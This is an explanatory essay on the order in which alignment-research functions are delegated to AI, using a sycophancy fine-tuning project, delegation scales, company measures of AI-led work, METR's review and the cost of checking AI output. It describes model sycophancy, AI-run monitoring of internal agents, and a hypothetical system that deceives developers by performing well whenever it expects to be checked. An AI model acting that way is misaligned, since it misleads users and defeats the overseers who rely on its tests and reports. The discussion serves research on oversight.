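# Which functions of alignment research are delegated to AI first, and which are held back

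## The seven functions of a research project, and what it means to delegate one

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It concerns a system's aims more than its ability or its morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that an aligned system may still be too stupid to finish the job, and that a system aligned with a scammer will help run the scam. Some of the work is theoretical, but much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model in a certain way, measure how its behaviour changes, and try to find where the method fails. Day to day, this is a lot like other machine-learning research, which is one reason to think AI could do part of it.

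Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about how much of alignment research to delegate to AI. In 2022 Ought, the organisation then building the research assistant Elicit, offered $200 to $2,000 for each written example of a research task that AI might take on. Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* also recorded the debate behind the offer. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, favoured automating alignment research as the way to solve the problem, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, disagreed because he thought that any system able to do such research well would already be dangerous, and that asking for a safe one was like asking for "nonwet water". Ought also worried that if AI could do the easy 70% of alignment but couldn't help with the hard 30%, the 30% would still hold everything up. If these percentages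 are shares of working time, automating a fraction *p* of the work speeds up the whole by at most 1/(1 − *p*), which is a factor of about 3.3 for 70% and 100 for 99%.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) turned the optimistic side of this debate into a plan. AI systems would do more and more of the research while people reviewed it, on the belief that reviewing such research is much easier than producing it. OpenAI conceded in the same document that the weakest models able to help might already be too dangerous. A year later, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team with a four-year deadline, 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured, and the aim of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". In an interview, Filan's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team's co-lead Leike said he expected AI to take over one type of task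 that every researcher does, then another, while people moved to whatever remained, rather than to replace researchers one at a time.

### Seven functions

Ought suspected that some of the disagreement was only apparent, because "alignment research" covers many kinds of task and people had different ones in mind. So it asked contributors to define each task by its inputs and outputs. A research project can likewise be divided into functions, each defined by its inputs and outputs.

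| Function | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Open problems, available people and money, views about what matters | A question, and a decision to spend time on it |
| Literature work | The question and the published research | An account of what others have found and what is missing |
| Experiment design | The question and the earlier findings | A plan: models, data, comparisons, measures, test set |
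| Coding | The plan | Programs that carry it out |
| Execution | Programs, data and computing time | Raw results and logs |
| Interpretation | Raw results and logs | A claim about what they mean |
| Final evaluation | The full record of the project | A verdict on whether to believe the claim, publish it or act on it |

Coding, execution and literature work are the lower functions. The higher functions are interpretation, problem selection and final evaluation, which determine what a project is for and what anyone should conclude from it. Experiment design lies between the two. The lower functions can still be difficult and slow. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and their descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses and planning take up fairly little of a project, while coding and debugging take far longer, even for senior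 people.

### One project, from question to verdict

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a researcher asks whether fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) reduces sycophancy when the examples show honest correction. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes a real version of this project, which Wei, Huang and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind.

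Choosing the problem involves more than picking a topic. Wei and colleagues studied both models that echo a user's politics, where no answer is correct, and models that give up a fact they had right a moment before. The question is also worded as if a model that gives way to the user less often is a better model, which causes trouble later.

When reviewing the literature, a researcher has to decide which earlier results still apply. Wei and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than the model it was built from. They noted in a footnote that ChatGPT and Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary trials. A summary of the first finding that omitted the footnote would be accurate but would mislead someone about to choose a model.

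The next function is design. Wei and colleagues took claims from 17 public datasets, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. To each claim they added the opinion of an invented user, a professor who agreed or disagreed with it, and they trained the model to give the correct answer regardless of that opinion. They reasoned that a model cannot learn to ignore a user's opinion about a claim it cannot judge, so before training each model they removed every claim it got wrong when no opinion was given.

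The choice of test set also matters. A held-out test uses questions kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well by remembering them. For one such test, Wei and colleagues wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and paired each with a user who claims to believe it. Because every sum was false, a model that had merely learned to disagree with everything would have earned full marks. They acknowledged this gap. They had tried true sums, but found that the models, especially small ones, could not reliably recognise a true sum even when no user had expressed a view.

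Coding turns the plan into programs that fill in the names and claims, train the model, and read and score its answers. This step also involves decisions. Wei and colleagues, for example, mixed five parts of new data with one part of ordinary instruction data. Someone also has to limit the length of the model's replies, and *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that this limit matters a good deal. When it stops a model before it has finished reasoning, caving in to user pushback and correcting itself behave like two outcomes of a single tendency to change the answer. With a higher limit, the two separate, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. The limit can therefore affect whether pushback looks harmful or useful.

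Execution means running the programs, watching for crashes and saving the results. Training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. A person or an agent can oversee such a run. An agent is an AI system that works through many steps toward a goal, issuing commands and responding to the results. Execution still requires choosing which saved version of the model to report on. Wei and colleagues used the one saved after 1,000 training steps.

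Someone then has to interpret the results. After training, the three larger models rejected nearly all the false sums, while the smallest agreed with all of them. Wei and colleagues thought the smallest model might be too small to tell true claims from false, in which case it would have passed the filter by guessing. They varied the strength of the filter, and the small model behaved badly at every setting. This fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

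Scores alone often cannot settle such a matter, so someone has to read what the model wrote. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) gives a held-out test example in which the user claims that prenatal vitamins cause birth defects, then asks whether pregnant people should take them. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly identified the claim as false in its written reasoning, but its answer still followed from the claim. A scoring program would count only a wrong answer, while a person reading the reasoning could see that the error did not come from ignorance and needs a different remedy.

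Final evaluation means judging what the results are good for. On opinion questions, the fine-tuned models sided with the user between 4.7% and 10% less often. Wei and colleagues also tested the models on two general benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models) and found no loss of ability. These results may be enough to publish, but changing a product that millions of people consult calls for a separate judgment with a higher standard. Wei and colleagues claimed only that the approach had general potential.

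### Back to the question

The table lists the functions in order, but the researchers Owen interviewed described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and results, and one said that research "goes in cycles". The sycophancy project shows why. Its weak point was the assumption that giving in less is always better, which became apparent only when somebody measured something else.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two rates at which a model changes its answers. The yielding rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons when the user objects without giving evidence. The updating rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when it receives evidence. A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. Ma and colleagues trained several small open models to hold firm under pressure,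 then measured both rates on held-out questions.

For one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, the outcome depended on the dataset. On PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, yielding fell by 41.9 percentage points and updating rose by about 10. On the fact-checking set EX-FEVER, yielding fell by 32.9 points, but updating fell by about 50. A researcher who used only PopQA would have reported a success, while one who used only EX-FEVER and measured both rates would have concluded that the training mostly made the model stubborn. A researcher who measured only yielding would have seen no problem on either dataset.

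After a result like that, the researcher has to decide how far back to go. She might return to the code and check the reply limit. She might return to the design and add a second measure, or some true sums. Or she might change the question, and ask whether any training can reduce yielding while leaving updating intact. Ma and colleagues tried the obvious answer, training on both kinds of example together, but in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset the two rates still did not improve together. The researcher will take none of these steps unless somebody notices the odd result and thinks it worth pursuing. If an agent runs the experiment and passes on only the average score, the person who would have asked about the smallest model's strange behaviour may never hear of it.

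### Three ways of handing work over

Delegating a piece of work to AI means letting the system do it and using the result without redoing it. For example, a researcher might need a program to score a model's answers. If she writes it herself, accepting a few suggested lines and reading each one, she is using AI as a tool. If she asks an agent for the whole program, tests it on twenty replies she has scored by hand and then relies on it, she has delegated under supervision. If the agent writes and runs the program and she puts the resulting percentage straight into her paper, she has delegated without review. The program might be the same in all three cases, but the chance that a person catches a mistake in it differs, and depends on how easily she can check it.

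In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published a finer scale in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, which rates single tasks from 0 to 5.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text; the work itself stays the same |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
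| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

The sycophancy project could be spread across levels 2 to 5 of this scale. Interpretation is at level 2 if the AI sorts the replies in which the model still gave in to the user, and the researcher reads them all and decides what went wrong. Experiment design is at level 3 if the AI drafts several test sets and she picks one, adds the true sums and fits it into the plan. Coding is at level 4 if she describes the training and scoring program she wants in two sentences, then corrects and approves what the AI writes. Execution is at level 5 if an agent starts the training run at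 night, restarts it after a crash and saves the results while nobody watches.

Levels 1 and 2 correspond to using a tool, 3 and 4 to supervised delegation, and 5 to delegation without review. The boundary between 4 and 5 is less clear than it looks in the table, because it depends on a person approving the output, and people can approve things they have not read. A coding task might be rated 4 even though nobody has looked at the code.

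The scale is part of a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research and development, which Epoch AI compiled from published studies and brainstorming. Envisioning's _O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) lists its six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The first five roughly match problem selection, experiment design, coding, execution and interpretation. Literature work and final evaluation don't have their own categories. Each category has its own inputs and outputs. Epoch AI split a task wherever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times, and took extra care with tasks that require taste.

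Listing the tasks is a better method than judging progress by whatever is easiest to measure, because it shows which parts of the job a rising benchmark score does not affect. The ratings are weaker evidence. They are the list-makers' own estimates, which Epoch AI calls quite subjective, and they cover AI development in general, including work such as keeping computer clusters running, rather than alignment research in particular. The list also describes how people work now, and some tasks could disappear without being automated. For example, agents that exchange information directly may not need anyone to write a summary memo.

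A rating for one task is also a much smaller claim than a rating for a project. Anthropic applied the scale to its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes what level 5 would mean for that research: an AI system finds a problem, works out what to do, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use, all without a person. To fix sycophancy, that system would have to notice that a model gives in to its users, decide that this matters, choose fine-tuning as the remedy, judge the results good enough, and release the corrected model. Anthropic reported no work at that level as of August 2026.

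## What has been handed over so far, and in what order

AI has taken over much of the work of alignment research since 2023, though not with full autonomy. Researchers delegated coding first and execution soon after. AI has since begun to design experiments, mostly where people set the goal in advance. People still choose the problems and decide which results to believe. The evidence for this order is good for coding and weaker for everything else. Most of it comes from Anthropic's accounts of its own AI research, of which alignment research is only a part.

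### From copied snippets to agents

In 2024 the order of delegation was still a forecast. All eight people Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation work such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed about how far it would go. The two most optimistic expected agents to write and run experiments from a plain-language description by about 2029, which would cover half or more of their own working time. Another called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

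The forecast order has held up well, but the change came sooner than most of the forecasters expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives a dated history of the change at the company. Until 2023, its staff wrote code by hand. Then they began asking chatbots for short snippets, which they copied into their editors. In 2025, they began using agents that could write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files. By mid-2026, agents also ran code and handed hours of work to other agents, which is close to what the two optimistic forecasters expected for 2029.

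Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase rose from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code as a research preview, to over 80% in May 2026. Output per engineer began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude started working alone for longer stretches. Anthropic therefore handed over writing code and running it at almost the same time. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity and not quality.

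Execution includes a lot of troubleshooting. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days the company would normally expect. Owen's interviewees had considered monitoring runs and resolving errors among the easier tasks to automate.

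They were less sure about performance engineering (making a working program faster or cheaper to run), and AI has advanced very quickly in this area. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

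There is less evidence about the higher functions, and much of it concerns what AI can do in a test rather than what anyone relies on it for. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI already helps to analyse results by drawing charts and finding patterns across runs. They also cite an early experiment on choosing among ideas, in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks.

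In the table below, "lead" means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

| Function | AI began to assist | AI began to lead | What people still do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2023, with short snippets from chatbots | 2026, after agents began writing whole files in 2025 | Set the goal, review the code, approve it | Anthropic; Mint |
| Execution | 2025, when Claude began to run code | 2026, when agents began to delegate hours of work | Decide which experiments are worth running | Anthropic |
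| Literature work | By 2022, when Ought was building Elicit | No dated evidence | Decide which earlier findings apply | Ought |
| Experiment design | By early 2026, in joint sessions with researchers | April 2026, in one project with a fixed score | Choose the problem and the scoring rule | Anthropic |
| Interpretation | By March 2026, with charts and patterns across runs | No dated evidence | Decide which results to trust | Chan and colleagues; Anthropic |
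| Problem selection | 2025, in tests of which idea would score better | Not yet, by Anthropic's account | Choose which problems matter | Chan and colleagues; Anthropic |
| Final evaluation | By 2026 for changes to code; no dated evidence for research conclusions | No dated evidence | Judge the findings and decide what to do about them | Anthropic |

The dates are rough, and the literature row has the weakest evidence. Owen's interviewees named studying other people's work as one of six parts of their job, but the chart summarizing their predictions omits it. Elicit's existence in 2022 shows that somebody was trying to automate literature work, but not how many alignment researchers relied on it.

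### How much of the work Claude leads

The table's date for AI leading on code comes partly from a second Anthropic measure, the R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. According to Mint, Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to rate how much of the work Claude was doing, based on Slack messages and other internal work records. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so roughly two thirds must have been at level 3, under close human direction.

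The index and the code figures can both be right, though they seem hard to reconcile. By the index, Claude was leading almost nothing in February. Yet early in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI (quoted by Chan and colleagues). An engineer who directs every step and reads every change is at level 3 even if she types no code. If coding is a large part of the work that the index covers, most coding cannot have reached level 4 by February, regardless of who wrote the code.

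The index also depends on AI for its ratings, which Anthropic has said it made with its own models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The records also omit some human work. If a researcher spends an afternoon working out what to test and then sends Claude a two-line request, Slack holds the request and Claude's long reply but not the afternoon's work, so a rater could easily give Claude too much credit. A constant bias like this would not produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, although a change in how staff write to Claude might account for some of it.

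The 26% figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research, so it cannot show which functions Claude leads. It might be nearly all coding and execution, or it might include a fair amount of experiment design. Epoch AI has suggested finding out by sorting a company's internal AI usage logs by purpose, with "writing experiment code" separate from "deciding what experiment to run next". Its own task list already makes distinctions this detailed. Under running experiments, for instance, it separates watching training runs for trouble from keeping the hardware healthy. But its ratings are for a single date, June 2026, so they can rank tasks by how much AI does now but will show the order in which tasks were handed over only if Epoch AI repeats them.

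At level 4 a person is supposed to supervise, but Anthropic has also delegated much of the monitoring to AI. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reads the transcripts afterwards. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review and passes about 50 to people. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which would mean that the system reads 50 to 100 million a week and that about one in a million or fewer reach a person through this channel. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour rather than bad science. Researchers presumably read a good deal of what their own agents produce, but at this volume people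 cannot read most of it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic's test on past changes found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot website.

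### What staff say they delegate and keep

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, from December 2025, describes a study that the company ran on its own staff that August. According to Shibu's summary in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (2025), researchers surveyed 132 engineers, interviewed 53 people at length, and studied internal records of how staff used Claude Code. Engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work, mostly the tedious part, so at least 80% still needed some of their attention. They also said that Claude let them succeed at technical tasks outside their usual expertise.

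This figure and the index should not be read as a trend. In August 2025, engineers said they fully delegated up to 20% of their work, and in the index six months later, Claude led less than 1%. Delegation surely didn't collapse in between. Engineers answering a survey may count many small chores, while raters going through work records may look at larger pieces of work. "Up to 20%" also includes people who fully delegated nothing.

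People's accounts of which work they keep for themselves are more consistent. Anthropic says the human advantage for now is research taste, meaning judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. One employee described it as seeing the bigger picture beyond the immediate task. But in Anthropic's own tests, Claude got better between late 2025 and April 2026 at picking the next step in an investigation, and the company thinks taste may be another skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires.

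Surveys are much weaker at measuring speed. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained in May 2026 why such answers deserve caution. It was reviewing another survey, on model use, which Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models could not automate research and development to a dangerous degree. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted its own earlier finding that people answering similar surveys are poorly calibrated. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated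 R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey itself.

METR agreed that the risk from these models was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own evaluations. Its objections to the sample size and answer options apply only to that survey. The calibration problem probably affects any poll that asks people how much faster AI makes them, and so also the fourfold estimate. It matters less for a question like "which tasks do you hand over?", where people only have to remember what they did.

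### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI makes a claim about a whole system rather than a share of work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said that people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, so a task can count as a success even if a person intervened. By Epoch AI's definitions, the intern looks like level 3 on many tasks and level 4 on others, similar to what Anthropic reports.

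OpenAI's next, larger goal, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". People still choose the problems for an intern that works on well-defined tasks, but a researcher that advances a field would presumably choose some of its own.

The comparable evidence from Google is thinner. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. They also cite a 2025 prediction by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". The code figure covers all of Google, including products unrelated to AI research, so it does not show that Google DeepMind delegates less than Anthropic. Together with Anthropic's figure, it suggests that coding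 came first at more than one company.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

Almost all the evidence so far comes from companies describing themselves. The main exception is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and staff interviews.

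METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure it called very uncertain. It cautioned that real improvement may be smaller, because the benchmark index it used covers tasks that are easy to verify. It also noted that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

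METR's findings match the index on the division of labour. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous AI contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

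The assessment also reports informal Slack polls in which staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence and pointed out that faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same factor. If the twelvefold gain were real but applied to only part of the work, that part would have to make up about 55% of the original working time for the whole to go twice as fast. People would then spend about nine tenths of their time on the rest, which would still go at its old speed. This is an illustration and not an estimate, since progress in AI also depends on computing power. But it is roughly the pattern one would expect if AI had taken over the lower functions and left the higher ones with people.

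METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Anthropic added that it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvement. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

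Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but it acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that a public account of what exactly drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap. That account is also the most likely place to learn which functions AI has taken over and how much each one matters.

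### How much of this is alignment research

Very few of these figures are about alignment. The code share, the automation index, the staff surveys and METR's estimate all cover Anthropic's engineering or AI research as a whole. OpenAI's intern is a general research system, and Google's figure covers the whole company's code. The order in the table is therefore mostly the order for AI research, applied to alignment because the daily work is similar. This inference is reasonable for coding and execution, since a program that trains a model to be less sycophantic is much like any other training program. It is weaker for interpretation and final evaluation, where alignment researchers often must judge things no benchmark measures.

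One dated item comes from alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. This division of work fits the order in the table, but a demonstration on a single problem doesn't show what alignment teams ordinarily delegate.

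During one week in July 2026, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that it classes as AI-driven. If the AI-driven part is a subset of the total, the AI-driven share of safety computing was about twice the AI-driven share of all research computing. For example, if AI drove a tenth of all research computing, it would have driven about a fifth of safety computing.

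Computing power is a poor guide to who does the work, so the higher AI-driven share in safety does not establish that safety researchers delegate more than their colleagues do. A few very large training runs may dominate the total, and they would lower the AI-driven share outside safety even if researchers in both areas relied on Claude equally. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing. "Safety" is also a broader category than alignment.

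Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear whether AI was raising productivity as much on safety teams as on other teams. Their simplest suggestions for companies were to test AI on both safety research and other research, and to ask staff on both kinds of team how much it helps them. Anthropic already polls its research teams, so it might only need to publish the answers by team to follow the second suggestion.

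## Why work that is cheap to check goes first

Coding probably went first because researchers can check it cheaply. Delegating a piece of work saves the hours it would have taken, but someone has to explain the task to the AI, check the result, redo it if it fails the check, and pay for any mistake that the check missed. The net saving is therefore:

hours to do the work oneself − hours to specify it − hours to check it − (chance of a detected failure × hours to redo the work) − (chance of a missed error × hours it costs later)

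The table applies this to two tasks. All the numbers are invented.

| Hours | An 8-hour coding task | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it oneself | 8 | 40 |
| Specifying it | −0.5 | −5 |
| Checking it | −1 | −40 |
| Redoing detected failures | 20% × 8 = −1.6 | 20% × 40 = −8 |
| Missed errors | 2% × 20 = −0.4 | 10% × 500 = −50 |
| Net saving | 4.5 | −63 |

The coding task could be the scoring program from the sycophancy project. The researcher can run it on replies she has already scored by hand, so she learns a lot from an hour of checking. The saving is also fairly robust, since a missed error would have to waste 245 hours, rather than 20, before delegating stopped saving time.

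Checking a choice of direction, by contrast, means reading the same papers and weighing the same alternatives as making it. If checking takes as long as doing, delegation cannot save time even when the AI is always right, because specifying the task takes extra hours. A bad direction that passes the check also wastes about three months, or 500 hours. If she skips the check, the 20% of failures that she would have caught also go through, and the loss grows from 63 hours to 115.

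People also choose bad research directions without AI, so the last line of the calculation should count only the errors that AI adds. Lijo (2026) measures errors this way in *Counting the Bandages* and points out that the figure can be negative. An AI that chose directions better than the researcher would save her months, but she would need good evidence that it chose better, and that evidence takes a long time to get.

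### What checking costs in practice

Checking and redoing AI work can use up most of the time it saves. *GDPval* (2025) compared AI systems with experienced professionals on 220 tasks from many occupations. The tasks took people 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review each result, and preferred GPT-5's work to the human version only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the whole task in the other 61% of cases, the speedup falls to 1.12 times. With the older GPT-4o, the same procedure was slower than working without AI.

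Newer models fail less often, but the time needed to review their work still limits the speedup. Lijo calculates that review time would have capped GPT-5's speedup at 3.6 times even if every result had been good. The calculation in *GDPval* does not account for the harm from catastrophic mistakes, as the paper acknowledges, so if anything it overstates the benefit of delegating work where such mistakes are possible.

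Lijo works out when it is reasonable to save review time by trusting the AI without checking. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to deal with if it gets through. Checking then saves time as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than this, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. A research group might get through that many small coding tasks in a few weeks. But it chooses only a few research directions a year and learns much later whether they were any good, so even a few dozen checked choices would take years. An AI equally good at both jobs would therefore earn trust in coding long before problem selection.

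The person who skips the check may not be the one who has to deal with the mistake. In the coding example, a researcher who doesn't check saves herself 7.5 hours if a colleague fixes whatever goes wrong. The group saves only 3.1 hours, less than the 4.5 it would have saved with the check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model this conflict between a worker and an institution in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026). They find that workers who are poor at checking can rationally delegate too much, even without overestimating the AI. They also find that a tiny difference in checking ability can move a worker from doing a task by hand to delegating it, or from checking the result to not checking it. If research groups behave like this, they may hand over a type of work suddenly after a small improvement in the tools.

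### From scores to arguments

In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise or lower a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats on its tests. Ordinary empirical science needs more judgement, because people have to decide whether an experiment was well run and what its results mean, but they can still settle many disagreements with another experiment, and sometimes with a proof. In conceptual research, people have to rely on thinking about the arguments and debating them, because they can't use an experiment or a proof to settle who is right. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include describing new threats, criticising approaches that nobody can test yet, and making an overall case that a system is safe.

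The sycophancy project contains all three. Researchers can check whether a model gives in to users less often by counting. Why the smallest model agreed with every false sum is an empirical question that further experiments could help settle. How much weight a model should give a user's opinion is partly a conceptual question that more data alone will not answer.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, since people have a good record of evaluating similar work in physics and biology. He is more worried about whether anyone could tell good conceptual research from bad, because disagreements in philosophy and politics often last for generations. He thinks current systems are already decent at philosophy, though, and that conceptual work might even be easier to automate in one respect, since it doesn't have to wait for experiments. Some conceptual questions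 can also become partly testable. Arguments about whether AI systems might deceive their developers were once almost entirely conceptual, and researchers can now test parts of them.

It is easy to check whether a metric improved, but harder to check whether it was the right metric. For example, the model that training made stubborn was a success if we look only at its yielding rate.

Partly for this reason, Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates designing measures from running experiments. The essay, which the research organisation Forethought published in November, divides alignment work as follows:

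- Empirical research designs and runs experiments, given some notion of what researchers are aiming for.
- Conceptual research works out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it.
- Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

Cotton-Barratt expects AI to take over empirical research first, because it needs much the same abilities as research on making AI more capable. He therefore sees little need to speed up that automation, and would rather people worked on better measures for the automated researchers to aim at. Direct work is closer to engineering, and some of it is easy to check in pieces. For example, a person can reread a sample of the training examples that an AI approved, but it is much harder to check whether the finished system has good aims.

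A problem also suits AI better if it splits into short pieces and agents can work on those pieces at the same time. The experiments on yielding and updating covered sixteen combinations of model and dataset, and a different agent could have run each one. A theory of when a reasonable person should defer to someone else is harder to divide, because the later steps depend on getting the early ones right. Even when the work can be divided, someone still has to check it. If each of the sixteen results takes an hour to check, the researcher has two days of checking to do, however quickly the agents finish. And without a clear measure of success, many agents can produce a lot of impressive work that leads nowhere. For example, an interpretability method (a way of studying a model's internal workings) might account for half of what a model does but miss dangerous behaviour in the last 1%.

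### Judging the work or judging the worker

People can check work by examining the output or by judging the process that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. A physicist can check the text for mistakes, while someone who knows no physics can ask who wrote it and whether other experts reviewed it.

Researchers usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, so they don't look for deliberate deception in every graph. They have less evidence that an AI system is trying to do so, so the same output may need a closer check when an AI produced it. The main way to get such evidence is to test a system on problems where people can check the answers, and then study whether its good behaviour carries over to problems where they can't. Interpretability may also help. A system that was deliberately misleading its developers could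 spoil the behavioural tests by performing well whenever it expected someone to check.

In the calculation, good evidence about the process lowers the estimated chance of a missed error without adding hours of checking. Bad evidence can lead a reviewer to check too little and miss errors. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs written by another AI, and told it that the writer's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When it knew the true rate, it let none through. Because the reviewer was an AI, the result is only suggestive about people.

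### One kind of problem, or all of them

Letting an agent write a scoring program requires much less trust than letting it run a project. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. It analyzes when a person who is unsure what an agent believes and wants should let it decide for her.

To prefer the agent's choice on every possible decision, she would have to trust its estimates completely, even if it shared her goals. On learning that it expected a payoff of at least some amount, she would have to expect at least that much herself. If its goals might differ from hers, they would have to agree almost perfectly. Whenever she would prefer one option to another after learning the agent's beliefs and goals, the agent would have to prefer it too.

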